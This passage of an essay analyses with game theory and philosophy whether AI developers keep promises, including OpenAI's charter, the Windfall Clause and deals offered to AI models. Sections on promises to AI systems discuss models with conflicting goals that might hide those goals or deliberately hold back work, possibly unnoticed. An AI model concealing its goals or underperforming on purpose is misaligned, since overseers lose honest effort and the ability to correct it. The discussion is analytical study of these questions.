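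If they are right that the race has no finish line, the future still matters a good deal to a developer. One that pulled ahead would need customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, so h might stay closer to 1% than to 10%. But the gain from breaking a promise could remain high. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line either, yet firms in it race when the risk is low because a lead is profitable for as long as it lasts.

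A developer's conduct also depends on what its leaders believe about the race, whether or not they are right. If they expect to win outright within two years, they will see little value in being trusted after that. They might promise to share the gains from winning, but once they had won, nobody could punish them for keeping everything.

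## Promises that fall due when the promisee can no longer punish

Some promises fall due only after the promisor has won. Suppose the developer in the running example promises the public a share of its winnings and then gains a decisive strategic advantage. The company still operates, but it no longer depends on anyone's trust, so h is in effect 1 and δ is 0, however patient the company is. It would therefore break its promise even for a gain worth a single day of trust. Detecting the breach would make no difference, because the people who saw it could do nothing about it.

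The promisees must decide whether to rely on the promise long before it falls due, while they can still resist the developer or refuse to help it. Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle that proponents of functional decision theory often discuss, has the same structure. An opportunist would cheat, as in any last round, so a promisee who wants a 90% chance that the promise will be kept must be 90% sure that the developer is disposed to keep its word. If the win comes suddenly, she can learn little about this from the developer's record, since an opportunist would have kept the same promises while it still needed trust.

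A winner might not escape all punishment. Courts might still be able to seize its assets, states could cut the power to its data centers, staff could walk out, and other firms could refuse to sell it chips. Suppose those who can still punish a breach control a third of the value of being trusted. The developer then stands to lose about 8 quarters' worth of trust instead of 24. It would still keep a promise if breaking it gained the equivalent of 4 quarters' worth, but not if the gain were 10.

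### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to assist a rival that comes close to building AGI first, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The company feared that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents this clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

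The clause would apply when OpenAI was about to lose the race, so breaking it would be a gamble. Suppose the company had a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100 quarters of trust if it raced on. If it lost, the winner and everyone else would stop trusting it, and it would lose 24 quarters of trust. Its expected gain would be 30 and its expected loss about 17, so it would race on. The threat of punishment deters less than usual here because the company would escape punishment if it won.

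OpenAI could also easily argue that the clause did not apply, because the charter does not specify who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious or how to estimate its chance of success within two years. No rival has signed a contract with OpenAI on these terms, so a rival that wanted to enforce the clause would probably have to rely on OpenAI's staff to protest.

It is no longer clear that OpenAI regards the clause as binding. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles for the company, none of which mentions stepping aside. Altman expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reported this as the end of the commitment. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026)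 described its work as guided by the five new principles, yet the old charter was still on its website late that month. By 30 November, OpenAI was arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument does not contradict the charter, but if OpenAI believes it, the company has a ready reason to keep competing.

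### A share of an enormous profit

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding agreement to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative technology could produce them. A short version with the same title (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested rates that work like income tax brackets.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
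|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The Windfall Clause gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion a year. For a firm signing in 2019 with a 1% chance of such profits and a 10% annual discount rate, the whole obligation would have an expected cost of only about $649 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

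The proposal's main attraction is that signing costs little, but that also creates the problem. The firm gains goodwill from staff, customers and governments as soon as it signs, and pays only after it has become rich enough to need that goodwill less. By then, one year's payment is about 750 times what the whole promise seemed to cost when the firm signed.

Reputation could still be enough if the winner remained fairly dependent on others. A firm that owes money every quarter saves every later payment by defaulting once, so it keeps paying only if each payment is less than δ times what distrust would cost it per quarter. With δ at 0.96, the firm in the example would pay as long as distrust would reduce its profits by about a tenth. But the clause demands most from the firms that others are least able to punish. A firm that earned half of world output would owe about 44% of its profits, and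 distrust would have to cost it about 45% of them to keep it paying.

Much of the legal debate concerns whether a company may sign at all, since shareholders might object that directors were giving away the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts judge such decisions by what directors could expect at the time, and they compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was small, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. Under Delaware law, shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue. *England & Wales & Windfalls* likewise dismisses the worry about directors' duties under English law.

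The recipients would also need to be able to enforce the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to treat it as binding, either as an ordinary contract or because the law protects people who reasonably rely on a promise. They also consider ways a firm might evade it, such as selling its most valuable AI to a company that had not signed, though the price of that sale would count as profit.

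The remedy for a breach may be a harder problem. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student warns that English courts might treat a term fixing how to calculate damages as a penalty and strike it out. If a court then valued the promise as it stood at signing, the firm could pay a few hundred million dollars once instead of the $488 billion a year it owed.

This assumes that courts still have power over the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful agents in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the recipients a stake in the firm, and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. The last idea is clever, but a firm willing to threaten a judge is unlikely to give its best model to the other side. The 2019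 paper had already conceded that the clause probably could not stop a firm from deliberately breaking its legal commitments.

Doubts about whether the winner will keep its promise would make AI less safe before anyone wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise to give away part of the prize to the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Suppose firms regard a rival's victory as 80% as bad as a disaster, and the leader's advantage is a fifth of the speed it would lose by making its system completely safe. The leader then cuts corners until its system has only a 25% chance of being safe. If the winner is certain to give 80% of the prize to causes that all the firms much prefer to a rival's victory (rating them only 20% as bad as a disaster), losing matters less and the leader chooses complete safety. But if everyone thinks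 the winner has only an even chance of paying, the chance of a safe system falls to about 38%.

Bova and colleagues also find that firms seldom want to withdraw from the clause once they learn who is ahead. This result is reassuring about firms still in the race, but it does not extend to the winner, because Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the winner pays. They call doubt about this assumption the largest concern.

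### From a profit cap to a legal duty

OpenAI once made a similar pledge. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit kept control, Fortune (2025) reported, but OpenAI removed the cap. In its place, the nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grew tenfold over 15 years.

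Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received every extra dollar of profit once investors had reached their cap. As a 26% shareholder, it gets 26 cents of each dollar. But a shareholder's claim doesn't depend on the company's willingness to give, and O'Keefe and colleagues had recommended an ownership stake for much the same reason.

The cap also had legal force, but OpenAI still dropped it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that OpenAI was still making losses in 2025, so the company could drop the cap before any payment to the public was due. A developer can rewrite a promise about extreme profits years before it falls due, while the public's loss still seems hypothetical. But other people can still respond at that stage. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG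 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to object, and the nonprofit stayed in control.

California's price for not objecting was a memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) on 27 October 2025. It replaces some of the trust that the public had placed in OpenAI with legal duties:

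- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
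- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These duties apply before any developer has won, which is their main advantage over a pledge to share a windfall. If OpenAI broke one next year, a court could act while the company still needed banks, customers and a legal system. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, counted 20 concessions to the two states and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

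The memorandum covers the late promises less well. It sets no limit on investors' returns. It requires the company to publish the 2018 charter, which it describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission", but it is unclear whether a court would read that as an order to assist a rival. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or to give up control of the company. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent to either change, although California reserved its other legal rights.

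The nonprofit's directors would have to do most of the enforcing, but *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners in October 2026, found that nine of the 11 also sat on the company's board. The memorandum had given OpenAI a year to appoint one more director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI did so about six weeks before the deadline. Lévesque argues that leading AI companies ultimately resolve such conflicts in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. If that is right, the outcome depends on whether California is willing to sue. If OpenAI ever gained a decisive advantage, a state court would find it as hard to restrain the company as the recipients of a windfall would.

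### Promises to AI systems

The promisee with the least power to punish may be an AI system. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a deal for models whose goals conflict with their developers' goals. The model agrees to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People agree to compensate it afterwards, provided they can verify that it complied and that it would spend the resources acceptably. By the time payment falls due, the developer may have replaced the model with a much better one and have no further use for it.

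The model also has unusual difficulty telling whether the offer is real, because developers routinely test models in invented situations and control most of what a model learns about the world. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* sets out rules that a developer could adopt to make its offers more believable. The developer would promise not to lie between a special pair of markers, with exceptions for false statements in a model's early training data and for tests on models that have learned not to trust the markers. Only designated staff could use the markers, and the developer would filter them out of everyone else's messages. A compliance officer would publish a quarterly report. Even without the markers, the developer would not make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that did not know about the policy.

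Forethought is much more cautious about payment. The draft expresses only an intention to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping, provided this would not significantly damage the company's other interests. It firmly commits to saving the models' weights, along with records of experiments that deceived them, so that payment remains possible. Like Anthropic's pledge to preserve its released models, this keeps the promisee in existence but gives it no way to complain.

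The law currently offers little help because, as Forethought points out, no law forbids defrauding an AI system. A developer could address this by making its promise to a legal intermediary, such as a trust that holds money for the model's benefit. The trustees could sue if the developer failed to pay, and they would not need to if it paid at the start. The model would still have to believe that the trust existed and that its trustees were honest. Such a trust would work best for modest sums, since no developer could deposit a share of its future gains today.

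### Would later models punish a breach?

A retired model can't punish its developer, but its successors might. Records of how the developer treated earlier models could enter the training data of later ones. A later model that learned of a broken promise would have reason to doubt its own deal, and might refuse to reveal its goals or to work as hard as it could. A developer that wanted future models' help would then have a selfish reason to keep its promises to old ones. In principle, later models could make this a repeated game, like that of a firm that serves a new customer each period.

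The first difficulty is that the developer chooses what later models learn, and so has considerable control over q. Forethought proposes that the company promise not to remove evidence of its own violations from the training data. But a company prepared to cheat its models could break this promise too, and the models would be poorly placed to find out. Public discussion gives them some protection. Forethought thinks it plausible that advanced models will be able to tell real internet conversations from fabricated ones, or will judge that a company is unlikely to bother to fake them.

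Later models must also be able to withhold something. A developer can retrain a model that it notices holding back, although a skilled enough model may escape notice. A model that simply wants what its developer wants will help without payment, so it has no reason to withhold work over how its predecessors were treated. Developers are trying to build such models. If they succeed, they will no longer need to make deals with later models, and will lose that reason to keep their promises to earlier ones.

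Most of these proposals postpone payment until the danger has passed. Suppose the developer owes each of ten successive models a payment of 4, measured in quarters' worth of trust, and the cooperation of future models is always worth 24 to it. If it pays each model before bargaining with the next, it never gains more than 4 by defaulting, and it stands to lose 24. If all ten payments fall due after the last bargain, it can save 40 by defaulting and lose nothing. Until then, later models can see only that the developer made promises and kept the weights, not whether it pays.

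Some people look further away for onlookers who might respond to a broken promise. Readers discussing a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quote its suggestion that breaking promises might deter other civilisations from trading with ours. One reader objects that a breach would only be evidence that others in a similar position also break their promises, and would not change what potential trading partners do. Nobody in this argument observes the breach and responds to it, so it does not restore a repeated game in the ordinary sense.

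People may be the more reliable onlookers. Staff who made the deals, or members of the public who think models deserve fair treatment, could object to a default as long as the company depends on them. A developer could also settle part of each debt early, while it still needs the next model's help. Later models could then judge it by its record of actual payments.

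## Can a disposition do what reputation cannot? Gauthier's argument

A developer that has won a race may no longer lose anything by breaking its word, though it did have something to lose earlier, when other people were deciding whether to trust it. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argues that a rational person would therefore become someone who keeps agreements, and would then keep them even when breaking them would benefit them more and nobody could punish them for it.

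### Choosing what kind of person to be

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer takes whichever action benefits her most on each occasion. A constrained maximizer does her part in an arrangement that benefits everyone on roughly fair terms, as long as she expects the others to do theirs. With people she expects to cheat, she acts exactly as a straightforward maximizer would, so she is not easy to exploit.

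Suppose Claudia and Laura will play their game only once. Before they play, each chooses a disposition, and each can see what the other chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the results, with Claudia's payoff first.

| | Laura is constrained | Laura is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Claudia is constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Claudia is straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Nobody gets 3 any more, because nobody keeps their side of the agreement when they can see that their partner is about to cheat. Whatever Laura chooses, Claudia does at least as well by being constrained as by being unconstrained, and she does better if Laura is constrained too.

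Gauthier thinks that people respond to your disposition, so they offer a constrained maximizer bargains that they refuse to a straightforward one. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that the constrained maximizer benefits from the opportunities her disposition brings, not from the choices she then makes. Someone who wants as much as possible for herself would therefore choose to be a constrained maximizer. Gauthier concludes that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even after the other side has kept its part of the bargain.

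Most of the controversy concerns that last step. Until then, Gauthier uses the Foole's own standard and asks which disposition benefits its holder most. Darwall (2022) describes how Gauthier then moves from the claim that people should accept a theory of rational conduct to the claim that the theory is correct.

Gauthier's argument does not depend on later dealings. A straightforward maximizer who values future trust will also keep promises while people are watching, but Gauthier insists that constrained maximization is "not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise" (quoted in MacIntosh 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*). McClennen notes that both kinds of person might play tit-for-tat in a long series of games. In a round known to be the last, only the constrained maximizer cooperates, provided she expects her partner to be constrained too. If both players are known to be constrained,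 neither expects a breach in the last round, so backward induction cannot begin.

If Gauthier had appealed to the value of future trust, his argument would have repeated Hobbes's reply to the Foole and failed in the same places. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) therefore stresses in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that constraint is not a way to earn trust and profit from it later.

### When people misread each other

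An early version of Gauthier's argument assumed that people could see each other's dispositions perfectly. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier dropped this assumption after a comment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Morals by Agreement*, people are "translucent", meaning others can identify their dispositions fairly reliably but not perfectly.

To work out how many mistakes the argument allows, let the payoff be 1 for exploiting a partner, u″ for mutual cooperation, u′ when nobody cooperates, and 0 for being exploited. Constrained maximizers make up a share r of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she misjudges him and is exploited with probability e. In all other cases nobody cooperates.

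A constrained maximizer starts from u′, gains u″ − u′ whenever she finds a partner like herself, and loses u′ whenever someone exploits her. She can expect

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)eu′.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u′, and gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits someone. He can expect

u′ + re(1 − u′).

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger. Rearranging gives the condition

p/e > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

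The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what constrained maximizers lose by trusting the wrong people, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

Dividing Claudia's and Laura's payoffs by 3 gives u″ = 2/3 and u′ = 1/3. If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so constrained maximizers must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats exploit them. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects 1.35 from a meeting, in the original units, and a straightforward maximizer expects 1.20. If e rises to 0.4, they expect 1.25 and 1.40, so cheating has the higher expected payoff.

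For these payoffs, the condition simplifies to p/e > 1 + 1/r. The table shows how demanding it becomes when constrained maximizers are scarce.

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/e must exceed | Highest tolerable e if p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 43% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 10% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% |

In the models of Kreps, Wilson and others, a 1% chance that a player was honest was enough to sustain trust through most of a long game. But if only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximizer, Gauthier's argument works only if people hardly ever mistake a cheat for one.

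The formula also treats r as fixed, although everyone else is choosing a disposition too. With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, constraint is the better choice only if more than about 29% of people are already constrained. Below that share, even constrained people have reason to start cheating. Universal cheating and universal cooperation are therefore both stable, and Gauthier's argument, like the folk theorem, cannot explain how people get from cheating to cooperation.

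In a related criticism, Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's calculation suits one person entering a population who simply follow rules. When two rational people face each other and both are choosing, he argues, they will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. Gauthier can accept part of this, because he says that constraint benefits a person only where a significant proportion of people are already constrained. But that condition means that a rational person in a society with too few constrained people would have no reason to be constrained.

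### A developer that customers can read

Customers who rely on a developer's promise can't exploit it in return, so the calculation is simpler. Suppose a trustworthy developer wins their trust with probability p, which is worth 1 to it. An opportunist wins their trust by mistake with probability e, breaks the promise and gets 1 + g. Being trustworthy pays if

p/e > 1 + g.

This condition doesn't depend on patience or on the chance that anyone will discover the breach, so it can hold in a last round or when a breach would stay secret for ever. But it does depend on the gain from breach, g. If g is 4, as in the running example, and customers recognise a trustworthy developer 90% of the time, the condition holds as long as they mistake an opportunist for one less than 18% of the time. If a race raises g to 20, that limit falls to about 4%. A bigger gain from breach therefore weakens this argument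 as well as the argument from reputation, because customers must judge character more accurately.

Uzan-Milofsky also questions how cooperators can exclude cheats. She imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a single competitor of cheating, he can't take steroids against the suspect and stay clean against the others. A developer that promises to slow down if its rivals do has the same problem. It might trust two rivals and distrust a third, but it can't slow down for only the two it trusts. Gauthier's argument works best for dealings that people can refuse to one partner while continuing with another, such as contracts and research sharing.

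### Binmore's objections

The economist Ken Binmore made two objections in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994). First, Gauthier assumes that people can see each other's dispositions. If they couldn't, the best plan would be to look constrained and cheat. Second, repeated play already explains cooperation, so we don't need a new theory of rationality. Grose and Paternotte, in *Social Norms*, report Binmore's view that the "game of life" is indefinitely repeated, and that neither evolution nor culture has prepared us for games that we play only once. He thinks people who cooperate in one-shot laboratory games are following habits that suit their ordinary lives.

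Gauthier's formula partly answers the objection about visibility by showing that people don't have to read each other perfectly, but it doesn't show that they can read each other well enough. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier describes the benefits of this skill in detail but says little about whether people have it or how they would develop it. As we have seen, a record of kept promises is not enough. For the rest of the argument, we can suppose that p is high and e is low.

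The objection about repetition doesn't apply to Gauthier's argument when Claudia and Laura meet only once, or when both know they are playing their last round. Binmore can explain cooperation in these cases as a habit carried over from elsewhere, but on his account a person who understood her situation would stop cooperating. Habit also doesn't easily explain the online ten-round experiment, in which more than a third of those who finished were still cooperating through the last round after hundreds of games. Even if Binmore is right about why most people cooperate, he hasn't shown that someone with no future dealings to protect has no reason to cooperate.

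Some one-shot cooperation can be explained without a new theory of rationality. *Translucent Players* (2016) models players who think there is some chance, α, that others will notice if they change their minds. Suppose Laura will keep her promise unless she notices that Claudia has decided to break hers, in which case Laura will break hers too. Claudia gets 2 if she keeps her promise. If she breaks it, she gets 3 if Laura doesn't notice and 1 if Laura does, which averages 3 − 2α. If α is at least one half, Claudia does no better by breaking her promise, even if she cares only about her own payoff.

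McClennen gives a similar example, in which each player can revise her choice after hearing the other's. A referee carries out the choices only once both have stopped revising. Neither player can cheat a partner who cooperates, so each does better by cooperating. He concludes that a constrained maximizer in such a game is just a straightforward maximizer in a more effective guise. Gauthier's theory is therefore needed only when the other side can no longer respond. Laura faces that situation once Claudia has done her part, and so does a developer that has already won.

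### Acquiring a disposition and acting on it

Parfit attacked the step from disposition to action. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer influence him, so there is no point in carrying them out. It was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make what the man does on the drug rational. As Parfit (2001) describes Gauthier's view, we should aim to benefit ourselves only with our dispositions, and an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits us. The robbery seems to be a counterexample.

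Gauthier could reply that the drugged man isn't responding to reasons at all, whereas Laura keeps her promise because she understands what she agreed to and what she gained by it. That difference is real, but his argument depended only on the benefits of having the disposition, and the drug has such benefits too. He would need to explain why only some useful dispositions make the actions they produce rational.

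MacIntosh applies the objection to the moment after Claudia has performed. Laura's disposition has already led Claudia to perform, and Laura could now get 3 instead of 2 by dropping it. She acquired it because it benefited her, and by the same reasoning she should now drop it. Claudia can foresee this, so the disposition gives her a reason to go first only if Laura can't drop it.

MacIntosh considers two ways to understand such a disposition. It might be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or the result of hypnosis, that makes Laura do her part even if she no longer wants to. In that case she has sensibly arranged to behave irrationally later. Or she might have come to want to cooperate with people who share that desire, strongly enough to outweigh the extra payoff from cheating. Doing her part is then voluntary and rational, but it isn't a constraint, because it is what she most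 wants to do. MacIntosh thinks this second reading fits most of what Gauthier wrote. It also makes Laura much like a person who avoids cheating because she would feel guilty, and the ordinary theory of rational choice can explain her behavior.

Companies can set up mechanisms of the first kind. One example is OpenAI's memorandum with California, which neither side can end alone. Such a mechanism can make a promise more reliable by limiting what the company can do, but it doesn't show that a company free to break its word would have reason to keep it. Companies may also find it easier than people to drop a disposition, because a company can replace its board or sell itself, while an honest person usually can't become dishonest overnight.

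### The toxin puzzle

In his objection, Parfit allows that someone could acquire a useful disposition. Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, casts doubt even on that. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will check your intention, and if you intend to drink, the money will be in your account by morning. You keep the money whether or not you then drink the toxin. You can't arrange for someone to force you to drink it, or bet a friend that you will.

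To get the money, you only have to intend to drink. But you know at midnight that by the afternoon you will already have been paid or not, and will have no reason to make yourself ill. Kavka concluded that you will probably be unable to form the intention, because people can't intend to do something without a reason to do it, even when the intention itself would be useful.

A promise to share an enormous profit has a similar structure. A developer may gain from sincerely intending to pay, since sincerity makes people more willing to help it. But if its leaders believe they will have no reason to pay after they win, they can't form a sincere intention just because it would be useful. They might develop one more slowly by hiring and promoting people who care about keeping promises for their own sake, but this would change what the company wants, as in MacIntosh's second reading.

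The puzzle poses no problem for someone who already thinks she has reason to do what she planned. She can intend to drink because she expects that she will. To use this reply, Gauthier must explain why the plan gives her a reason, and both he and McClennen tried to do so.

### Sticking to a plan

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) develops the idea of resolute choice. Suppose Laura judges each decision afresh, by what she can still get. She foresees that she would cheat once Claudia had performed, so she can't honestly offer to reciprocate. Claudia can tell, so she refuses to go first and each gets 1. A resolute Laura plans to reciprocate, later treats performing as part of that plan, and gets 2.

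McClennen writes in his 1988 paper that a resolute person never acts against the preferences she has for the available actions when she chooses, and that it is therefore perhaps misleading to call her constrained. Her preferences depend on how she came to face the choice. Laura would take the 3 if it simply appeared in front of her, but she prefers to perform when Claudia has relied on her plan. McClennen accepts that most theorists would think it irrational for preferences to vary with context, but he answers that such preferences are sometimes useful, and hence rational.

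This is a much better description of how an honest person thinks than a hypnotic compulsion is. But it leaves open what Laura should do if she doesn't form the preference. After Claudia has helped her, she may compare the 3 and the 2 and feel no pull towards the plan. McClennen can tell her that resolute people do better over the whole course of events than people who reconsider at every step. That is a good reason to be resolute, but it is less clearly a reason for someone who finds that she isn't resolute to carry out the plan. A critic will say that usefulness has again justified the disposition and not the act.

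### Gauthier's revision

Gauthier later changed his view. Uzan-Milofsky writes that Gauthier stopped defending the details of *Morals by Agreement* in 1993, and that he turned from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma to problems of assurance, which involve plans, intentions and trust over time. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asked whether carrying out a plan would leave the person better off than if she had never adopted it, instead of judging an action by the disposition it came from, as he had before.

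Laura passes this test. She gets 2 by keeping her promise, and she would have got 1 if she had never promised and Claudia had refused to go first. The 3 she could get by cheating isn't part of the comparison. Drinking the toxin also passes, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

The result is different for failed threats. Gauthier had once argued that nuclear retaliation could be rational if it had been rational to adopt the intention to retaliate. Under the new test, a country that threatened retaliation and was attacked anyway should not carry out the threat, because doing so would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat. The test therefore avoids some of the most alarming consequences of the old view and lets Gauthier distinguish Laura from people with other useful dispositions.

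The revision also releases promisors from some promises. Suppose a developer wins a contract worth 10 quarters of trust by promising outside tests. If the tests reduce that gain by 4, the developer is still 6 ahead of where it would have been without the promise, so it should run them. If they turn out to reduce it by 12, keeping the promise leaves the developer 2 behind, and the revision no longer gives it a reason to do so.

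Gauthier's revised theory is more defensible, but it is weakest for promises that fall due after a win, which are also the ones reputation protects least. Under the revised test, a firm that signed the Windfall Clause has reason to pay only if it gained at least as much by signing as it must now give away. The goodwill from signing might have been decisive, but if the firm would have won anyway, it would have been better off not signing and has no reason to pay. Gauthier's earlier theory could still have required it to pay, as long as the disposition to honour such clauses was worth having when it signed.

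### Reasoning as a team

In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* (2016), Sugden proposed another way to read Gauthier. He relates Gauthier's ideas to team reasoning, in which each person asks what "we" should do and then does her part. If Claudia and Laura reason like this, they compare the outcomes for them as a pair, see that both are better off if both perform than if both breach, and perform. Neither has to choose a disposition first and then work out whether to act on it, so Parfit's gap doesn't arise.

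The Foole can now object to the premise, asking why he should think as a member of a team when he would get more by thinking for himself. Uzan-Milofsky makes much the same objection to Gauthier, who defines fully rational people as pursuing mutual advantage, unlike ordinary maximizers, who pursue their own. She argues that this definition already contains the impartial morality that Gauthier hoped to derive from it. Team reasoning may well describe how many decent people think, but a defender of the redundancy claim hasn't agreed to reason that way.

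### How much of the redundancy claim survives?

Gauthier's argument applies to only a small group of cases once we set aside repeated games and games in which a partner could still react to a change of mind. In these cases, the other side has already done its part or can no longer respond, nobody else will punish a breach, and people could tell reasonably well beforehand what kind of promisor they were dealing with.

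In these cases Gauthier gives a good reason to have become trustworthy, and the Foole should accept it because it appeals only to self-interest. It also doesn't rely on later dealings, so a self-interested person has a reason beyond reputation to be trustworthy, at least where others can read character well enough.

But the justificatory version of the redundancy claim concerns whether a rational promisor has any reason besides reputation to perform when the time comes. A defender of the claim can agree that Laura was wise to become constrained and still hold that she acts irrationally when she turns down the 3. To refute this, Gauthier needs a principle on which a reason to have a disposition is also a reason to act on it. The simple principle in *Morals by Agreement* implies that the drugged man's behaviour is rational too. Resolute choice and the test in *Assure and Threaten* are more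 plausible, but to accept either, the defender must stop judging actions by what they can still achieve, which is the standard in dispute. The defender has no proof of that standard either. So the justificatory version survives as a claim about single acts, though it is much less interesting than it first appeared.

A promisee doesn't need to settle that dispute. Claudia has to find out whether Laura has the disposition and whether Laura could drop it after Claudia has performed. She should also consider how often people in her position misjudge this. If breaking a promise is worth as much to a developer as being trusted for 100 quarters, and people recognise a trustworthy developer 90% of the time, a developer does better by being trustworthy only if people mistake an opportunist for a trustworthy developer less than 1% of the time.

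## Does functional decision theory add a reason to pay?

Gauthier had trouble showing that Laura should still keep her promise once Claudia has performed. Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) hold that keeping the promise at that point can itself be rational, even if Laura loses something by doing so and nobody will ever respond to a breach.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town only if she will pay him once they arrive. He can't force her to pay later, but he is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. He believes her and drives her to town. Should she now pay him?

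In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value the rescue at $1,000,000, set the payment at $1,000 and assume the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. They compare FDT with its two main rivals.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act with the best effects. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so the traveller should refuse. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. A choice often matters under EDT because it is evidence of what others predicted. But the traveller already knows that she is safe, so she would learn from paying only that she is $1,000 poorer, and she should refuse under EDT too. In the desert, followers of either theory can foresee that they will refuse, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly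 leave them there.

A follower of FDT asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The driver made his prediction by working out what that procedure would output in town. If the output is to pay, he very probably foresaw this and rescued her. If it is to refuse, he very probably drove on. She would rather be rescued and pay than be left behind, so she pays.

She doesn't believe that her payment affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the traveller and the driver's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. If both are working, it would be odd to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. They call this kind of link subjunctive dependence.

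Under functional decision theory (FDT), not every correlation is a reason to act. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers get cancer more often, but the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. She will cooperate with an exact psychological twin, however, because the twin reasons as she does. If Claudia and Laura followed FDT and reasoned identically, they would either both perform and get 2 each or both fail to perform and get 1 each, so each would perform even without a promise.

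Many people's intuition that the traveller should pay is weak evidence for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a puzzle with the same structure, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box only if she expects you to leave behind $1,000 in a second transparent box. When people imagine seeing both boxes full, most think you should take both, although this is equivalent to refusing to pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the hitchhiker story may have moral overtones, since the traveller would be betraying someone who saved her life. If so, people may favour paying out of gratitude.

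### How accurate must the driver be?

Let V be the value of rescue, C the cost of paying and a the chance that the driver predicts correctly. A traveller who would pay gets a ride with probability a and then keeps V − C. One who would refuse gets a ride only if the driver makes a mistake, with probability 1 − a, and then keeps all of V. The policy of paying is therefore better if

a(V − C) > (1 − a)V,

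which gives

a > V/(2V − C).

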